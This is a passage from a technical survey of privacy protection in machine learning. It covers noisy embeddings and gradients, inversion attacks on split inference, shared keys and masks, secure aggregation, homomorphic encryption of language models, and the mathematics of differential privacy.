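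These results are strong evidence that σ = 0.01 does not protect short texts, but weaker evidence about long documents. The attacker also needs to query the embedding service a great many times to build its training set, which an operator might notice.

### Pictures from noisy gradients

An attacker can use a diffusion model as a ready-made prior for pictures. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to attack training in which each device computes a gradient from its own pictures and adds Gaussian noise before sending it. The attacker has the noisy gradient of a single picture and a copy of the model in training. The diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. After each step, the attacker calculates the gradient that the current picture would have produced,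 then adjusts the picture slightly to bring that gradient closer to the noisy one.

Meng and colleagues tested the diffusion model on a different collection of faces from the one it was trained on. The model under attack was a small neural network. The table gives the average squared error per pixel, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Variance of the noise on the gradient | Squared error per pixel |
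|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| 0.001 | 0.0039 |
| 0.01 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 |

If brightness were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing mid-grey for every pixel would give an error of 0.083, so the attack recovered nothing useful at the highest noise level. At a noise variance of 0.01, the seven earlier attacks had errors from 0.039 to 0.219, and the new attack's error was only slightly below the lowest of these. The new attack's advantage was far larger on gradients without noise.

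The figures for noisy gradients also overstate how well a real attacker would do. The reconstruction first approached the true picture, then moved away from it as later steps began to fit the noise in the gradient. Meng and colleagues report the error at the best step, which they found by comparing with the true picture. A real attacker does not have that picture and would have to guess when to stop. Reconstruction is also harder when one gradient mixes several pictures. Without noise, going from one picture to eight lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of picture quality, from 41 to 12 decibels.

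### How much the prior contributes

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) used a similar method against split inference in *DRAG*. Their attacker knows the layers that run on the device and uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to search for a realistic picture whose embedding matches the one the server received. The targets included CLIP, a widely used image model, tested in a 12-layer version. When the device ran all 12 layers, the reconstructions scored 0.93 for similarity to the originals, measured with another image-recognition network, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier attack scored 0.65.

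Lei and colleagues did not test added noise, so DRAG is not evidence about how well noise protects privacy. But one of their experiments isolates the contribution of the prior, which is the attacker's knowledge of what pictures look like. They replaced Stable Diffusion with a diffusion model trained only on pictures of bedrooms and kept the embedding, the device's layers and the search procedure the same. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.72.

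They did test other defences. Retraining the model so that its embeddings depended less on the input lowered the score to 0.81. Removing half of the embedding's channels (groups of its numbers) lowered the score to 0.32, but the attacker raised it to 0.76 by ignoring channels with unusually small values. As with DAEI, the defence looked much better before the attacker adapted to it. The tests used only 30 pictures.

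### Prompts from a split language model

For text, the prior can be as simple as a list of words. Fan's attack, ActInv, assumes the server knows the layers that run on the device, here the first five blocks of a language model. The server starts with a random embedding for each word of the prompt, runs these through its own copy of the layers and compares the output with the numbers the device sent. It then adjusts all the embeddings at once to reduce the difference, and repeats this process 2,000 times. Finally, it replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary. The attack takes about 40 seconds on one graphics card for a 100-token prompt.

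Fan added Gaussian noise to the numbers the device sends and measured what share of the tokens in the reconstructed prompts were correct. The prompts were general questions.

| Noise variance | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 78.7% |

At a noise variance of 1, the attack failed on the Qwen model, but the model also became far less useful. When asked why some people enjoy being scared, it wrote about investments. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that as the noise grew, the attacker recovered slightly fewer tokens, while the model's text became much worse.

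ActInv ends with the rounding described earlier, which usually still finds the right word. Fan also found that some of the layers on the device barely magnify the noise as the attacker works backwards through them, so a small disturbance in the device's output causes only a small error in the estimated words.

### Why this is not subtraction

When two releases reuse the same noise draw and the attacker knows one of the inputs, it can compute the draw from that input's release and subtract it from the other release. In the other cases, the attacker never learns the draw. Averaging repeated releases works because each one gives new evidence about x. Correlated features and learned priors help the attacker use information already in the release, but they add no evidence about the particular input.

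Wang and colleagues' embeddings contained plenty of redundancy. Suppose an embedding of 768 numbers has length 1. The average square of each number is then 1/768, and at σ = 0.01 the SNR is about 13. By the formula ½ log₂(1 + SNR), the noisy embedding can carry up to 1.9 bits per number, or about 1,460 bits in total. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most 480 bits, and ordinary English contains far fewer because it is predictable. The noisy embedding therefore had more than enough room for the whole sentence. At σ = 0.02 the limit is about 800 bits, which is still enough. At σ = 0.1 it falls to about 68 bits, or four to five tokens if every token is equally likely, so no denoiser could recover an unpredictable 32-token sentence. That much noise would probably also make the embedding much less useful for search.

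An attacker can use prior knowledge of English to recover much of the text, even when its estimate of the embedding is still far from the true one, because hardly any of the embeddings compatible with the noisy one belong to an English sentence. In DAEI's case, roughly a quarter of the words did not match the original.

Whether a noise level is high enough therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. The level σ = 0.01 was enough against Vec2Text in 2023 but too low against DAEI in 2026. Lower bounds on reconstruction error must use the prior of the best-informed attacker. The sender has to choose σ before the release, while attackers can keep improving their models afterwards. Anyone who copied a database of embeddings in 2023 can run the 2026 attack on it, and the owner can no longer add noise to that copy.

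## What changes when someone knows the noise?

A sender can tell one receiver the noise draw, which then works as a secret key shared between them. In the running example, the device sends y = 0.7 to everyone and privately tells the doctor that n = −0.9, so the doctor can recover x = 1.6.

The doctor classifies 84.1% of people correctly at every noise level, so the device can raise σ without harming the doctor's work. At σ = 30, the advertiser, who has only y, classifies 51.3% correctly and gets less than a thousandth of a bit of information about d. But the noise gives no protection against the doctor, who can recover the exact input with the key and use it for any purpose.

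If the device can reach the doctor privately, it could send x that way. A key still helps because the device and the doctor can agree on it long before there is any data to send, and because the noisy copy remains useful to people without the key.

### How much randomness a key needs

*Successive Refinement of Privacy* (Girgis, Data and colleagues, 2020) shows how small such a key can be. In the simplest case, x is one bit, such as a yes or a no. The sender and the chosen receiver share a key bit, which is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). The sender flips x if the key bit is 1, then publishes the result. Here ε is the privacy budget, which means that the published answer can shift the odds about x by a factor of at most e^ε for anyone without the key.

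At ε = 1, the sender flips 27% of answers. Someone without the key who thought yes and no equally likely will put the probability of a true yes at 73% after seeing a published yes. The receiver with the key can undo any flip and know the answer for certain. This is Warner's survey, except that a chosen person also learns where the spinner stopped.

The entropy of the key bit measures how much randomness it contains:

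0.27 × log₂(1/0.27) + 0.73 × log₂(1/0.73) ≈ 0.84 bits

Perfect secrecy, in which the published bit reveals nothing, requires 1 bit of randomness, or one fair coin toss. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that no smaller key can achieve it. A sender who accepts a limited leak needs 16% less randomness.

Girgis and colleagues extended this result to inputs with any number of possible values. The key must have at least as many possible values as the input, and the least entropy it can have falls as ε grows. For an input with ten possible values, this lower limit is 3.32 bits at ε = 0, 3.15 bits at ε = 1 and 0.50 bits at ε = 5. They suggest that a census office could publish randomised answers and give the government the keys, which would take less space than a second, clean copy of the data. With ten possible values and ε = 5, the keys take 85% less space, but a published answer can shift the odds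 between two possible true answers by a factor of 148, so the public copy protects very little.

They also proved that a sender cannot save randomness by reusing a key. Protecting a hundred answers takes a hundred times as much randomness as protecting one. Suppose the sender uses one key bit for two answers. The sender then flips both or neither, so the published answers match if and only if the true ones do. Anyone can tell with certainty whether the person answered the same way twice, which no value of ε allows. The same rule applies to a group of people who share a key.

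A long record therefore needs a long key. Engineers usually avoid sending one by using a stream cipher, a program that stretches a short secret into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The minimum that Girgis and colleagues proved applies to attackers with unlimited computing power, while a stream cipher protects only against attackers who lack the computing power to break it.

### One public copy, several noise levels

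The sender can also reveal part of the noise. Suppose the device adds two independent draws to x = 1.6. One is −0.9, from a bell curve with variance 1, and the other is 1.4, from a bell curve with variance 3. The device publishes the sum, 2.1, and gives the doctor only the 1.4. The doctor subtracts it and gets 0.7, a release at σ = 1, which allows 76.0% accuracy. Everyone else has a release at σ = 2, which allows 67.3%. As with Alice's and Bob's copies earlier, combining the two releases reveals nothing more about x than the doctor's release alone.

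Girgis and colleagues do the same with bits by flipping in stages. To give the doctor ε = 2 and the public ε = 1, the sender flips the answer with probability 0.12 and then flips the result with probability 0.20. The public's answer is wrong 27% of the time. The doctor gets the key for the second flip and undoes it, leaving an answer that is wrong 12% of the time. This takes 1.24 bits of randomness per person, compared with 1.37 bits for two separate releases. The saving approaches half as the two privacy levels get closer.

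In these schemes, the sender chooses all the noise levels before publishing. Koufogiannis and colleagues developed a method for data owners who change their minds, which doesn't require choosing the levels in advance. Suppose an owner has published a number at ε = 0.5 with Laplace noise, which has standard deviation σ = √2/ε = 2.83. The owner now wants to allow ε = 1 in total. A second, independent release could use only the remaining 0.5, so its noise would also have σ = 2.83. Averaging the two copies would reduce σ to 2.

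Koufogiannis and colleagues get σ = 1.41, the same as for a single release at ε = 1. They choose the new draw so that it is identical to the old one with probability (0.5/1)², or one in four. Otherwise, the old draw equals the new one plus an independent Laplace draw with σ = 2.83, so the old copy is only a noisier version of the new one.

Each new draw depends only on the most recent one, so the owner can lower the noise in as many steps as needed. The owner can send a buyer the difference between the two draws instead of a new copy, and the buyer can use it to remove part of the noise. Koufogiannis and colleagues suggest using the method in RAPPOR, where Google could ask for more accurate reports about a browser feature that it suspects is malicious. The owner cannot raise the noise again, because the buyer already has the more accurate copy.

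### Masks that hide the input completely

A value released with Gaussian noise always reveals something about the original value x. A release of 0.7 makes an x near 0.7 more likely than an x near 5, and increasing σ reduces this difference without removing it. Removing it would require noise that is equally likely to fall anywhere on the number line, which is impossible because the line is infinitely long.

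Cryptographers avoid this problem by using numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 99. The sender draws a mask from the same range, with every value equally likely, adds it to x and subtracts 100 if the result is 100 or more. With x = 37 and a mask of 85, the sender publishes 22. Each possible x has exactly one mask that produces 22, and all masks are equally likely, so the published number contains no information about x.

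For the same reason, a receiver without the mask cannot do the agreed task. In the running example, everyone gets 76.0% accuracy with Gaussian noise at σ = 1, whereas with a uniform mask everyone except the key holder would have to guess. To use a mask, the sender also has to round the data to whole numbers within a limited range.

Masks can also cancel one another, which lets a server learn a total without seeing any of the numbers in it. This is secure aggregation, which companies use to train models on data from many phones. Suppose three phones hold 5, 8 and 4. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret mask, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. If the masks are 61 for phones A and B, 27 for A and C, and 90 for B and C, then, wrapping around at 100:

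A sends 5 + 61 + 27 = 93
B sends 8 − 61 + 90 = 37
C sends 4 − 27 − 90 → 87

The server adds these to get 217, which wraps around to 17, the correct total. Each message alone looks like a random number. If a phone loses its connection before sending, its masks do not cancel, so real protocols let the remaining phones reconstruct the missing masks. The total is exact and can itself reveal information. For example, if A and B work with the server, they can subtract their own numbers from it and get C's.

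Secret sharing applies the same idea to more complicated calculations. The sender splits each number into shares for several servers, so that a single share reveals nothing. Devulapalli, Cadambe and colleagues describe the classic version in *Differentially Private Distributed Matrix Multiplication*. To protect a number A, the sender draws a random R and gives server 1 the value A + R, server 2 the value A + 2R, and so on. The shares lie on a straight line whose value at zero is A, so any two of them determine A. If each server multiplies its share of A by its share of a second number B, the products lie on a parabola whose value at zero is A × B. Three points determine a parabola, so the calculation needs three servers.

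With uniform random numbers and wrap-around arithmetic, three servers give an exact product and no single server learns anything. Devulapalli and colleagues studied what two servers can do with real numbers and ordinary noise. For inputs with an average square of 1, the smallest average squared error that such a scheme can guarantee is 1/(1 + 1/σ²)², which is 0.25 at σ = 1 and 0.81 at σ = 3. Always answering zero gives an error of 1. Adding a third server removes this error, but the sender then has to trust that no two of the three will cooperate.

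*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adapts secret sharing to split inference. The device divides an embedding into three incomplete parts, sends each to a different server, and combines the answers. This needs up to 100 times less computation on the device than running more of the model there. But unlike true secret shares, each part still carries information about the input. The evidence of privacy is that the attacks they tried on the parts reconstructed pictures poorly.

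### Taking the noise off the answer

Sometimes the party that adds the noise wants another computer to do a calculation and plans to correct the result. This works exactly if the calculation only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. For a weight w,

w(x + n) − wn = wx

With w = 3, x = 1.6 and n = −0.9, the other computer receives 0.7 and returns 2.1. The party that knows n subtracts 3 × (−0.9) and gets 4.8, which is 3 × 1.6.

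Slalom, a system Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, uses this to speed up trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. These areas are much slower than graphics cards. Slalom keeps the input in the protected area, masks it and sends it to an ordinary graphics card for the large matrix multiplications. The protected area then subtracts the effect of the mask, which it calculated in advance. DarKnight, a related system, mixes several inputs with one another and with noise before sending them to the graphics cards.

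Slalom's masks use wrap-around arithmetic, so the model's numbers have to be rounded, which lowers accuracy. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) instead adds ordinary noise calibrated to a DP guarantee and keeps the model's usual number format. That format limits the size of the noise, because a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits. If the noise is 1,000,000 and x is 1.6, the computer stores the sum as 1,000,001.625, and subtracting the noise gives 1.625. If the noise is 100,000,000, the computer rounds the sum to 100,000,000, and subtracting the noise gives zero. Batan Arachchige and colleagues calculate how large this rounding error can get and choose ε so that it does not change the model's answers.

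In tests on two language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the system ran nearly twice as fast as one that kept the whole model in the protected area, and up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models. An attacker who saw the graphics card's inputs without noise reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy. With noise, even an attacker trained on noisy inputs did hardly better than guessing words that are common in unrelated prompts. The user still has to trust the chip, and the tests did not cover attacks that extract information from the protected area's timing or power use.

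The correction is exact in these systems because the noise is removed before the next nonlinear step. Nonlinear steps let a neural network do more than one large multiplication could, but noise cannot be subtracted after them. One common nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If x = 1.6 and n = −1.9, the server receives −0.3 and returns 0, when the correct answer is 1.6. Subtracting n from 0 gives 1.9, which is also wrong. Someone who knows x and n can get the right answer only by applying the step to x. For a whole language model, that means running the model, which is what the user wanted the server to do.

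*Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a small network to estimate the correction. The user's device looks up the embedding of each word, adds noise and records it. The server runs the rest of the model on the noisy embeddings and returns one embedding for the whole text. The device feeds this result, the noisy word embeddings and the recorded noise into the small network, which estimates what the server would have returned without noise. The server trains this network beforehand on public text with noise it generates itself, so the training uses no private data.

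With the same privacy budget, this improved performance by more than 10% on average over earlier methods. Mai and colleagues also argued that a server that doesn't know the noise cannot remove it as well as someone who does, and derived a minimum for the server's error. Like the Cramér-Rao bound, this minimum assumes an unbiased estimate, so a biased one could have a lower error.

*Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method suits simple classification but not writing text, and that a 1,024-token input to an 8-billion-parameter model requires the device to send over 16 megabytes. The paper's replacement compresses the embeddings and uses random rounding as the noise. The server then places a few trained embeddings in front of the noisy ones to make the model more tolerant of noise, with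 no correction to the answer afterwards. The device therefore doesn't have to run a denoiser, but it no longer benefits from knowing which noise it drew.

### Noise inside encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data it cannot read. The user encrypts the input, the server works on the encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the result with a secret key. Unlike the doctor in the running example, the server never gets the key.

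Encryption of this kind uses a large mask and a small amount of noise. In a toy version, messages are whole numbers from 0 to 9 and arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. To encrypt 3, the user multiplies it by 100, adds a mask of 742 and a noise draw of 4, and sends 46. To encrypt 4, the user does the same with a mask of 515 and a noise draw of −7, and sends 908. The server adds the two and returns 954. The user subtracts both masks, wraps around and gets 697. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 700, so the answer is 7.

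The mask hides the message. The user calculates the mask from the secret key and some random numbers sent openly with the message. Without the noise, an attacker who knew a few messages could find the key by solving ordinary linear equations. The noise makes these equations slightly wrong, and nobody knows a practical way to solve them in that form. The key holder can round the noise away because it is much smaller than the gap between possible messages, as with the widely spaced inputs described earlier.

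Each calculation on encrypted numbers makes the noise grow. In the toy version, the answer is wrong once the total noise exceeds 50. The standard remedy is bootstrapping, in which the server resets an encrypted number's noise without decrypting it (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026, *Cachemir*). Bootstrapping is slow, and a language model needs it many times.

Recent systems for encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which works with approximate decimals. Decrypting gives an approximation of the original numbers, so some of the noise remains, as Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in their paper on Themis, an open-source system of this kind. CKKS can only add and multiply, so engineers also replace the model's nonlinear steps with polynomials that approximate them. These errors can be very small. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) decrypted the final internal numbers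 of Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and found a relative error of 0.035%.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Fan, Chen and colleagues needed 366 seconds on one H100, a high-end graphics card, to process an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. TurboFHE took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 on eight, though the two systems approximate the model differently. Generating text takes longer, because the model has to run again for each token. Yu and colleagues report just under 100 seconds per token, so a 200-token answer could take more than five hours.

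Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, compared 62 systems that use homomorphic encryption, secret sharing or both. The largest model any of these systems ran with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. Das, Azad and Saxena projected the resource requirements for a 70-billion-parameter model from each system's published results.

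| System | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected time per token, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (secret sharing, with keys from a trusted dealer) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes |
| PUMA (secret sharing among three servers) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee (secret sharing and homomorphic encryption) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS (homomorphic encryption), 32 queries at once | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes |
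| NEXUS, one query | 28 minutes | 4 hours |

Without encryption, a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so these systems are a thousand to a hundred thousand times slower. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and made different security assumptions. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems.

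Communication is also a bottleneck. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the systems that exchange messages during the calculation would send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which takes 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit connection. SIGMA's time does not include delivering its keys, which contain random masks that the servers can use only once. A single query to a model of this size would need about 1.4 terabytes of keys. Sending them over a fast local network takes about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the calculation itself.

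## What does differential privacy guarantee, and how much noise does it need?

A noise level that stops today's attacks may fail against later ones, as happened with text embeddings. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one person's data can change a result. This limit holds regardless of what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have, or what methods they invent later. The amount of noise needed can be calculated in advance.

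### The definition

Take a program M that reads a dataset, uses random noise and releases a result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, so that e^ε is about 1.65. Suppose also that an insurer who reads the result would raise Ann's premium with probability 10% if the dataset held someone else's record in place of hers. With her record in the dataset, that probability is at most 16.5%. An attacker who initially considers two versions of Ann's record equally likely can end up at most 62% sure of either, even if the attacker already knows every other record.

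The term δ allows for rare failures and must be tiny. A program that publishes each person's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 10,000 people and δ = 0.00001, it would expose at least one person in about one run in ten.

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning general facts. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part. The protection also depends on what counts as one person's data. A film service can hide any single rating and still reveal that a viewer loves westerns, and hiding the viewer's whole history takes more noise.

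Under central DP, D contains everybody's data, while under local DP each person runs M only on their own data, so D and D′ are any two inputs that person could have had. Warner's survey satisfies local DP. With p = 0.75, a yes is three times as likely from a member of group A as from anyone else, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

The noise has to hide the largest difference that one person can make to the answer. This is the sensitivity, Δ. For a list of numbers, Δ is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent bell-curve draw to each number in the answer, with

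σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

The formula is valid for ε below 1. Halving ε doubles the noise. δ matters much less, since cutting it from 0.00001 to 0.0000000001 raises the square root only from 4.84 to 6.82.

To see where ε and δ come in, suppose the true answer is a with Ann's record and a + Δ with another record in its place. The attacker sees y = a + n and compares how likely y is under each. The logarithm of the ratio is

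Δ²/(2σ²) − Δn/σ²

The release moves the attacker's log-odds towards the truth by an amount that depends on the noise draw n and follows a bell curve with standard deviation Δ/σ. Because n has no largest value, no ε bounds this shift for every draw, and δ accounts for the draws where it exceeds ε. Laplace noise has heavier tails and keeps the shift within ε for every draw, so it needs no δ. But its sensitivity is the sum of the absolute differences, which can be 55 times as large as Δ for a list of 3,072 numbers.

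If an input is unbounded, Δ is infinite and no amount of noise is enough. The feature x in the running example is unbounded, so the device would first have to clip it, for instance by replacing values above 3 with 3 and values below −3 with −3, which makes Δ = 6.

### Processing cannot weaken the guarantee

Suppose someone runs the released result through a program f, such as a denoiser. Let T be the set of all results that f turns into something in S. Then f(M(D)) lands in S exactly when M(D) lands in T, so

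Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The output of f therefore has the same guarantee as the release. If f uses random numbers, the argument holds for each possible value of them, and so on average too. f may also use outside knowledge, such as an image generator trained on a billion pictures, as long as it does not use the private data again.

### Each release spends more of the budget

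If two releases use independent noise, the probability of seeing a given pair of results is the product of the two probabilities. The factors e^ε multiply, so the ε values add, and so do the δ values. By this rule, a device that sends the same input 100 times at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 has a total ε of 50 and a total δ of 0.001.

Simple addition overstates the cost. Averaging 100 Gaussian releases cuts the noise level to a tenth, so together they have ε = 4.5 with δ still at 0.00001. For other kinds of noise with δ = 0, k releases at ε each satisfy DP with a total of

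ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

if one accepts a failure probability of δ′. Suppose a person's data enters 10,000 databases over a lifetime, each with ε = 1/801. Adding the budgets gives 12.5. The formula gives about 1, with a failure probability of about one in 80 trillion.

For small ε, the total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of releases. Model training releases a noisy gradient at every step, which can mean thousands of releases.

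### One image, or the average of 10,000

Suppose 10,000 people each hold an image of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), scaled to have Euclidean length 1. They want differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001.

Under local DP, each person's device adds the noise. Two lists of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so Δ = 2 and the noise added to each number has σ = 2 × 4.84/0.5, or about 19.4. Across 3,072 numbers, the noise has a length of about 19.4 × √3,072, or 1,070, while the signal has a length of 1.

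Under central DP, a trusted party averages the clean images and adds noise once. Replacing one person's image moves the average by at most 2/10,000, so σ is 10,000 times smaller than under local DP.

| Release | σ per number | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One person's image with local noise | 19.4 | 1,070 |
| Average of the 10,000 noisy images | 0.19 | 10.7 |
| Clean average with central noise | 0.0019 | 0.11 |

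Averaging the locally noised images reduces the noise by a factor of only √n, which is 100 here, while the trusted party reduces it by a factor of n, or 10,000. The local average is therefore 100 times noisier than the central one, and matching the central result would take 100 million people.

At this privacy budget, a single noisy image is useless for any task that concerns that image. By the formula for mutual information, it carries at most about 0.002 bits of information about the original. Even a receiver who knows that the original is one of two maximally different images picks the right one only 52% of the time. Differential privacy quantifies the trade-off between privacy and accuracy but does not remove it. At the same budget, a trusted party that collects many people's images can still release a usable average of them.

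### The gap is not a flaw of Gaussian noise

Three statisticians calculated minimax rates to find out how far any local method could close the gap. A minimax rate describes the smallest error that any method can guarantee, whatever distribution the data come from. Here, the method includes both the noise and the calculation afterwards.

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds*, showed that Warner's spinner is an optimal way to run a survey under local DP. At ε = 0.5, each answer indicates the respondent's true group 62% of the time. If the population is evenly split between the two groups, 10,000 such answers are as precise as about 600 truthful answers to a direct question.

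*Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) shows that, for some problems, local DP with ε below 1 cuts the effective sample size from n to at most ε²n. For many problems in which each person holds d numbers, it falls to about ε²n/d. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 people at ε = 0.5 give an effective sample size of at most 2,500 if each holds one number, and less than one if each holds an image of 3,072 numbers.

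For a simple mean, the effective sample size can be far below even ε²n, which *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) calls "perhaps disturbing". Suppose the server knows only that the values have variance 1, so rare values may be huge. Each device clips its value at ±T, which can shift the average by up to 1/T, and adds noise in proportion to T/ε. The squared error is then about 1/T² + T²/(ε²n). With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, the best T gives a squared error of 0.04, the same as a noise-free sample of 25 people. The median avoids this problem because a device only has to report, with noise, whether its value lies above or below a given number, so an extreme value needs no more noise than an ordinary one.

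These results concern facts about a population. The server in split inference wants something else: the right answer for one encoded input.

### Can an encoding hide an input and still be useful?

Adding noise is one way to encode inputs one at a time before a model sees them. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) asked in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* whether any encoding could hide the inputs and still keep a model accurate. In their test, the attacker picks two inputs with the same correct label, receives an encoding of one and must tell which one was encoded. This test is more lenient than DP, which also covers pairs with different labels.

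Their main theorem makes three assumptions. First, the scheme encodes inputs separately from their labels. Second, models trained on the encodings classify encoded inputs, not only clean ones, clearly better than chance. Third, the same encoding works for many unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with about as many yes answers as no answers.

If these hold, the attacker can use the models to tell which input an encoding came from. Suppose it trains models for 100 such questions, each right on 90% of encoded inputs, and runs the unknown encoding through all of them. If the encoding came from input A, about 90 of the 100 answers will match A's true answers and only about 50 will match B's, by chance, so the attacker picks A. The closer the models' accuracy is to 50%, the less the attacker learns.

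An encoding built for one question can be an exception to this argument. For example, replacing every input with its correct label hides everything else and gives perfect accuracy, but whoever builds the encoding must already know how to label every input. Carlini and colleagues proved that, in general, either an attacker can tell the encodings apart or the scheme yields a nearly perfect classifier. Suppose no one can classify a certain kind of picture with more than 95% accuracy. If a model gets 90% of encoded pictures right, an attacker can tell the encodings apart at least 85% of the time.

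The bound is far weaker when a trusted party encodes a whole dataset at once. It then guarantees the attacker an edge over guessing of only about 1/(3n), or 0.00003 for 10,000 people, which is consistent with the small loss of accuracy under central DP.

The result also changes without the premise about encoded inputs. With enough noisy records, a learner can still find the best rule for clean inputs, as in the running example, although each record alone reveals very little. This is consistent with the theorem, and the minimax rates determine how many records the learner needs.

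The main reply to the theorem is that hiding which of two known inputs was sent is a demanding goal, and many people would be content if the attacker could not reconstruct their picture. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out this weaker protection, because what counts as a successful reconstruction depends on the context. Noise can largely prevent reconstruction without hiding which input was sent. In the example with 25 features at σ = 3, the attacker could hardly reconstruct any deviation, yet an attacker who holds the full clean records of two typical people from the same class can tell which of them sent the release 88% of the time. The bounds that Maeng, Hwang and their colleagues derived for split inference guarantee only the weaker protection, against reconstruction.

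A scheme without a proven bound can also fail to meet the weaker goal. InstaHide, an encoding that won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, blended each private picture with another private one and several public ones, then flipped the signs of pixels at random. Carlini and colleagues removed the effect of the flips by taking absolute values. They trained a network to recognise which encodings shared a source picture, grouped those encodings, and solved the resulting equations for the originals. From 5,000 encodings of 100 pictures, they recovered nearly identical copies of all 100.

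### Getting the same guarantee with less noise

The classical formula for σ adds more noise than it needs to. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) replaced it with an exact condition. Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

A computer finds the smallest σ that meets the condition. In the image example, σ falls from 19.4 to 14.1 with local noise and from 0.0019 to 0.0014 with central noise. This cuts the noise variance by almost half for the same privacy guarantee. The condition also works for ε above 1, where the classical formula can fail. For a target of ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the classical σ actually gives δ = 0.000023.

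The condition can also be run backwards, to find the ε of a noise level that someone chose for other reasons.

| Release | Δ | σ | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, x clipped to ±3 | 6 | 1 | 43 |
| Running example, x clipped to ±3 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Running example, x clipped to ±3 | 6 | 42 | 0.5 |
| Text embedding of length 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 21,000 |

At σ = 3, the attacker's average reconstruction error was close to its maximum. But ε is still 10 because differential privacy covers the worst case, and an attacker can tell x = 3 from x = −3 with 84% accuracy. At σ = 42, ε is 0.5, and the receiver gets the class right about 51% of the time.

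*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) sets σ from the highest success rate the sender will allow an attacker. In the local example, σ = 8.0 limits an attacker choosing between two images to 55% accuracy. This is a different guarantee, and at ε = 0.5 the same noise gives a δ of about 0.003, almost 300 times the original target.

Changing the shape of the noise looked more promising. A mechanism called product noise, proposed in December 2025, picks one random direction and moves the whole answer along it by a constant times a single draw from a bell curve. When the answer is a long list of numbers and δ = 0.00001, the average squared length of this noise is about 1/127 of what the classical Gaussian formula requires. In one test, a simple classifier of news articles with this noise added to its weights got 95.6% right at ε = 0.1, compared with 93.8% for one without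 noise. At an ε of about 0.003 it got 74.5%, while exactly calibrated Gaussian noise reached 70.8% with an ε ten times as large.

The noise does not provide the stated guarantee, so these figures do not show a better trade-off. Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, proved that in the limit of long lists, no added noise with the same average squared length gives more privacy than Gaussian noise, for any δ used in practice. Their proof first shows that the noise might as well be equally likely to point in any direction, since one person's data could move the answer in any direction. In a list of T numbers, such noise of length L hides a change about as well as Gaussian noise with σ = L/√T. Varying L between releases does not help, because the short draws lose more privacy than the long ones gain.

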